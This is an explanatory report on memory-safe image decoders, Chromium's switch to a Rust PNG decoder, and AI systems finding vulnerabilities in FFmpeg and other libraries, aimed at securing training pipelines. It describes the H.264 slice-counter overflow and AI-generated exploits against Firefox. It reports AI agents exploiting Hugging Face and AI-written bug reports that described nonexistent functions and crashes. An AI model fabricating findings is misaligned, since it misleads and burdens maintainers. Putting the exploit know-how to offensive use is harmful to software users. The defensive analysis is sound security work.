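Rust also lets programmers mark a block of code as unsafe and handle raw memory addresses in it, which some programs must do to work with hardware. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a flaw in such a block. Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model first offered only to selected partners, found that code inside a virtual machine could write outside the intended memory of the program running the machine. The model could not build a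 working exploit from the flaw.

Decoders can be written with little or no unsafe code. The Rust library image-png contains none, according to *PNG Decoder/Encoder* on docs.rs. Another Rust decoder, zune-png, uses unsafe code only for processor-specific instructions, according to *Zune-png* on Lib.rs.

### Chromium's new PNG decoder

Chromium, the open-source browser on which Chrome and Edge are based, used to decode PNG images with the C library libpng. In tests described in a December 2024 status report (Chromium, 2024), the Rust library image-png took 2.85% longer than libpng to decode more than 1,500 images from the 500 most popular websites. Its overflow checks may have accounted for the whole gap, since removing them everywhere would have saved at most about 3.2%.

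The developers found no functional differences on those pictures, but their tests turned up several elsewhere:

- Some colours in partly transparent pictures differed by one brightness step.
- If one frame of an animation was damaged, the new decoder still showed the others.
- Interlaced images, which load in several passes, looked darker during the first passes.
- The new decoder ignored two kinds of metadata for high-dynamic-range pictures.

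The developers of Skia, Chromium's graphics library, also noticed that the Rust library accepted a gamma (brightness correction) value of zero. Zero is invalid but occurs in real files, so they added their own check.

The Rust decoder became the default on all Chromium platforms with version 139 in August 2025, according to Shnatsel (2026) in *Rust PNG crate gets even faster, used by GNOME and Chromium*. Chromium later removed the setting that controlled the switch, in a code change titled *Remove kRustyPngFeature*. Shnatsel, writing on the library's own blog, says compatibility needed surprisingly little work because the project already tested its code on tens of thousands of real images, including malformed ones. Chromium's list of differences was longer than this suggests, although most hardly affected people browsing the web.

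Shnatsel also published speeds, averaged over 2,848 images. Wuffs, in the table, is a memory-safe language for handling untrusted file formats.

| Decoder | Language | Ryzen 9 7950X (megapixels per second) | Apple M4 (megapixels per second) |
|---|---|---|---|
| image-png | Rust | 411 | 388 |
| Wuffs' PNG decoder | Wuffs | 381 | 318 |
| libpng | C | 219 | 208 |

At these rates, the Ryzen processor would decode a 12-megapixel PNG in about 29 milliseconds with image-png and 55 with libpng. Chromium's earlier comparison was much closer because the browser had its own tuned version of zlib, the library that decompresses PNG data. The programming language does not determine the speed, and Blend2D's *High-Performance PNG Codec* claims that a C++ decoder is faster than all the others. The Chromium case shows that a team no longer has to give up speed to get a memory-safe PNG decoder.

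Chromium's developers applied the same standard to JPEG XL, a proposed successor to JPEG. They had removed experimental support for the format in 2022. DevClass' *Google’s Chromium team decides it will add JPEG XL support* reports that they later invited a decoder on condition that it was fast and memory-safe. Support returned through a Rust decoder called jxl-rs, which users have to switch on, according to Neowin.

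### Decoders that Python programs can use

Training jobs that use the usual packages still decode images with the C and C++ code in OpenCV and Pillow. A Python program can use a Rust decoder only if somebody has compiled the decoder into a Python package or another library that Python can call.

One such library already exists on Linux. Since September 2025, GNOME's older image library, gdk-pixbuf, has been a thin layer over a newer one that uses Rust decoders for most image formats. Shnatsel lists Fedora, Ubuntu and Arch among the distributions that have adopted the change. Python programs can call gdk-pixbuf through GNOME's bindings, but GNOME built it for desktop apps, so a team would have to measure whether it decodes images fast enough to keep a GPU busy. Wrapping image-png in a small Python package is probably easier, and a team could use the package for PNG files while still decoding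 JPEGs in a sandboxed C library.

Documents are easier to parse in memory-safe languages because text extraction doesn't need to be as fast. Apache Tika is written in Java, and pypdf reads PDFs in pure Python. Both still need the document checks described earlier, and memory safety no longer protects the program if it passes a PDF's embedded images to a C decoder.

Video has the largest gap in safer decoders. The Python video loaders mentioned earlier all depend on FFmpeg, which is written in C and assembly. Rust decoders exist for individual codecs, such as rav1d for AV1, but rav1d keeps assembly code from the C decoder it replaces. A full replacement for FFmpeg would have to cover H.264 and every other codec in a dataset. A team that trains on video should therefore expect to run C code and should put its strongest sandbox around video decoding.

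### Ten years of continuous fuzzing

Google's engineers were fuzzing FFmpeg at scale before OSS-Fuzz existed, and their work led to about a thousand fixes (Jurczyk and Coldwind, 2014, *FFmpeg and a thousand fixes*). OSS-Fuzz made such testing free for open-source projects in 2016. By November 2024 it had helped maintainers fix more than 11,000 vulnerabilities, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Google OSS-Fuzz Harnesses AI to Expose 26 Hidden Security Vulnerabilities*.

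OSS-Fuzz tests only the library code that its fuzz targets reach. A fuzz target is a small program that passes the fuzzer's input to one function, and each part of a library needs its own. Language models can write these targets, and Google's team had found 26 flaws this way by November 2024, including one that had been in the encryption library OpenSSL for about two decades. Over two weeks in spring 2026, another project generated 472 targets for 58 libraries used by Chrome. FuzzingBrain's *What Changed Since the Last Campaign* counts 30 flaws reported and 16 confirmed so far.

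The libwebp flaw appeared only with rare values that fuzzers almost never supply, so more fuzzing targets would not have exposed it. A program that reads the source code can look for those values directly.

### AI-found flaws in FFmpeg

The clearest example is a flaw that Mythos Preview found in FFmpeg's decoder for H.264, a very common video codec. H.264 divides each frame into slices, and FFmpeg keeps a table that records which slice owns each block of 16 by 16 pixels. The table stores slice numbers in 16 bits, and FFmpeg used the largest possible value, 65,535, to mean "no slice". But the counter that numbered the slices had no such limit. In a frame with 65,536 slices, numbered from zero, the last would be number 65,535, and the decoder would mistake a position outside the picture for part of that slice and write there.

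Ordinary frames have a handful of slices, so the mistake never appeared in normal use. Carlini and colleagues trace it to code from 2003 that became vulnerable after a rewrite in 2010. Automated tools had run the faulty line five million times, according to PiunikaWeb (2026), citing Anthropic. The overflow is only a few bytes long, and Carlini's group thought it would be hard to exploit. A Rust decoder with the same mistake would normally have stopped instead of writing out of bounds.

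Three AI searches that covered FFmpeg show how quickly the cost has fallen.

| System | Announced | Result | Reported cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google's Big Sleep | August 2025 | About 20 flaws in several projects, including FFmpeg | Not given |
| Anthropic's Mythos Preview | April 2026 | The H.264 flaw and others, three of them fixed in FFmpeg 8.1 | About $10,000 |
| Depth First's agent | June 2026 | 21 flaws | About $1,000 |

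The last row comes from IlSoftware.it's *FFmpeg*. Penligent, a security vendor, adds that nine of the 21 flaws had CVE numbers and that the oldest dated from 2003. The two costs aren't strictly comparable, because Anthropic's covered several hundred runs and many findings that it had not yet published. But $1,000 for 21 flaws is less than $50 each, which criminals can afford as well as companies.

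Many of the flaws are in formats that hardly anyone uses. Big Sleep reported one in the code for a video format from a 1995 game, *Rebel Assault II*, that affected only the game's first 10 to 20 frames. FFmpeg's volunteers called the report "CVE slop", according to It's FOSS's *FFmpeg Calls Google's AI Bug Reports "CVE Slop"*. That criticism is fair for people who play ordinary videos, but such flaws matter more in a training pipeline, where whoever makes a file chooses its decoder. JFrog, a software security company, makes this argument about a 2026 heap overflow in MagicYUV, an obscure video-editing codec that every default FFmpeg build includes. A codec allowlist protects a pipeline from flaws in the codecs it excludes, including flaws that nobody has found yet.

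Anthropic's list also includes out-of-bounds writes in the image libraries ImageMagick and libvips, and an out-of-bounds read in a third image library, OpenEXR, one of those in which the Qihoo 360 team found flaws in 2017.

### More reports than repairs

Finding a flaw helps only once a maintainer fixes it, and many early reports came without a fix. *FFmpeg thanks Google for the bug reporting* (Jacobs) describes the dispute over a Google policy that starts a 90-day countdown to disclosure whether or not a patch is ready. FFmpeg's developers objected that a rich company was setting deadlines for volunteers. They were friendlier in April 2026, when Anthropic sent working patches.

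Maintainers also had to deal with useless reports. Daniel Stenberg, who leads the download tool cURL, stopped paying for bug reports in February 2026 after AI-written ones described functions and crashes that didn't exist. According to Elektroniktidningen's *New problem*, good reports had replaced nearly all the false ones within months, but the good ones take longer to handle. Stenberg's *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (2026) estimates that each report takes hours to days of work and says that few include a fix. Linus Torvalds, the creator of Linux, complained that different people kept finding the same bugs with the same tools, according to Help Net Security's *AI is drowning software maintainers in junk security reports* (2026).

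The maintainer of radare2, a tool for analysing compiled programs, received 372 reports from Anthropic's scanner in one night. In *Myths in R2Land*, pancake (2026) found no false positives among them, although the project had already fixed every bug that an OpenAI system found earlier in the year. If each report took four hours to check and repair, one person working on a hobby project would need 1,488 hours, or about 37 working weeks. Mozilla shipped 271 fixes for flaws that Mythos had found in a single Firefox release, but by pancake's account more than 100 developers worked on them for about two months.

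Anthropic's own counts are the best measure of the backlog. The May figures come from a message to a security mailing list, *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026).

| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Projects | 281 | 680 |
| Flaws reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Known to be patched | 97 | 629 |
| Not known to be patched | 1,499 | 4,458 |

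Over those 164 days, Anthropic reported about 21 flaws a day and maintainers patched about three a day. The patched share doubled from 6% to 12%, but the backlog nearly tripled. Some of the flaws in the backlog may not be real, because Anthropic sent 3,225 of the reports without an outside check. The error rate is probably low, since outside firms had confirmed 94.2% of the findings they reviewed. VulnCheck, a company that tracks vulnerabilities, points out that some patches were released before Anthropic's reports, so other people had probably found those flaws first.

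Automated patches could reduce the backlog. In July 2026, OSS-Fuzz began sending C and C++ projects fixes written by CodeMender, a Google AI agent. Kilian and Ingram (2026) say in *From Finding to Fixing* that the system tests each patch and that Google engineers review each one during the trial period. They don't report how many patches maintainers have accepted.

### Whether attackers gain more

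Carlini's group expects defenders to benefit more in the long run, as they have from fuzzers, but concedes that attackers may have the advantage for a while. The evidence that more bugs get fixed is solid, since anyone can inspect the patches, but the evidence about attackers comes mostly from experiments. In one, the group asked models to exploit flaws in Firefox 147's JavaScript engine that Mozilla had fixed in version 148. Anthropic's earlier Opus 4.6 model succeeded twice in several hundred attempts, and Mythos Preview produced 181 working exploits. In another, Mythos Preview gained full control over the execution of ten fully patched programs from OSS-Fuzz's collection.

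Anthropic has a commercial interest in presenting its models as powerful, but the July 2026 breach of Hugging Face is independent evidence that AI can find and exploit flaws. AI agents found and exploited several unrepaired weaknesses there. Restricting access to one model doesn't keep its findings secret for long. After Anthropic published the H.264 flaw, other researchers found it again with their own AI tools, though they already knew a flaw existed. Willy Tarreau, who maintains the network software HAProxy, considers secrecy periods pointless for flaws that widely available tools can find, because someone else may publish them the next day.

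### Clusters that keep old versions

A training cluster with pinned versions is in a similar position to the Firefox experiment. Pinning means recording the exact version of every package and installing those same versions each time, so that later runs can reproduce earlier experiments. Because pinning also keeps out bug fixes, the cluster doesn't benefit from AI bug-finding. It still faces all of the risk, since anyone can compare the old code with the new to see what the maintainers fixed.

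Bressers (2026), in *Finding missing security backports with Roi Nisimi*, interviewed a researcher who looks for fixes that are in a project's development code but missing from its released versions. Bressers says this comparison used to be very hard and is now very easy. The method should work at least as well on a version from two years ago. Some teams use old code without choosing it, such as the FFmpeg 5.1 that opencv-python wheels still contained in early 2026. The 5.1 series came out long after the H.264 mistake of 2010, so those wheels have the flaw unless their builders added the fix separately.

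Repeating an experiment requires the same pixels but not necessarily the same decoder, so a team that keeps the arrays from its decoding sandbox, with their hashes, can update the decoder at any time. For a billion 256 by 256 pixel images, the arrays take up about 197 TB uncompressed. Storing them is a significant expense, but the cluster then doesn't have to decode the images in every run.

A team without the storage can test whether an update changes the output by decoding a sample of images with both versions and comparing the bytes. PNG is lossless, so the outputs should differ only in details such as the transparency rounding that Chromium's developers found. JPEG decoders may round differently, and a change of one brightness step in some pixels will rarely matter to a model, but it will prevent the team from reproducing earlier results exactly.

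If repeating a run exactly requires the old decoder, the team can keep that version in the sandbox and update everything else, including the sandbox itself. Sandboxes have vulnerabilities too. Anthropic's list includes an out-of-bounds write in Firecracker, which is written in Rust, and a flaw in runc that let a crafted container image write to the host's files.
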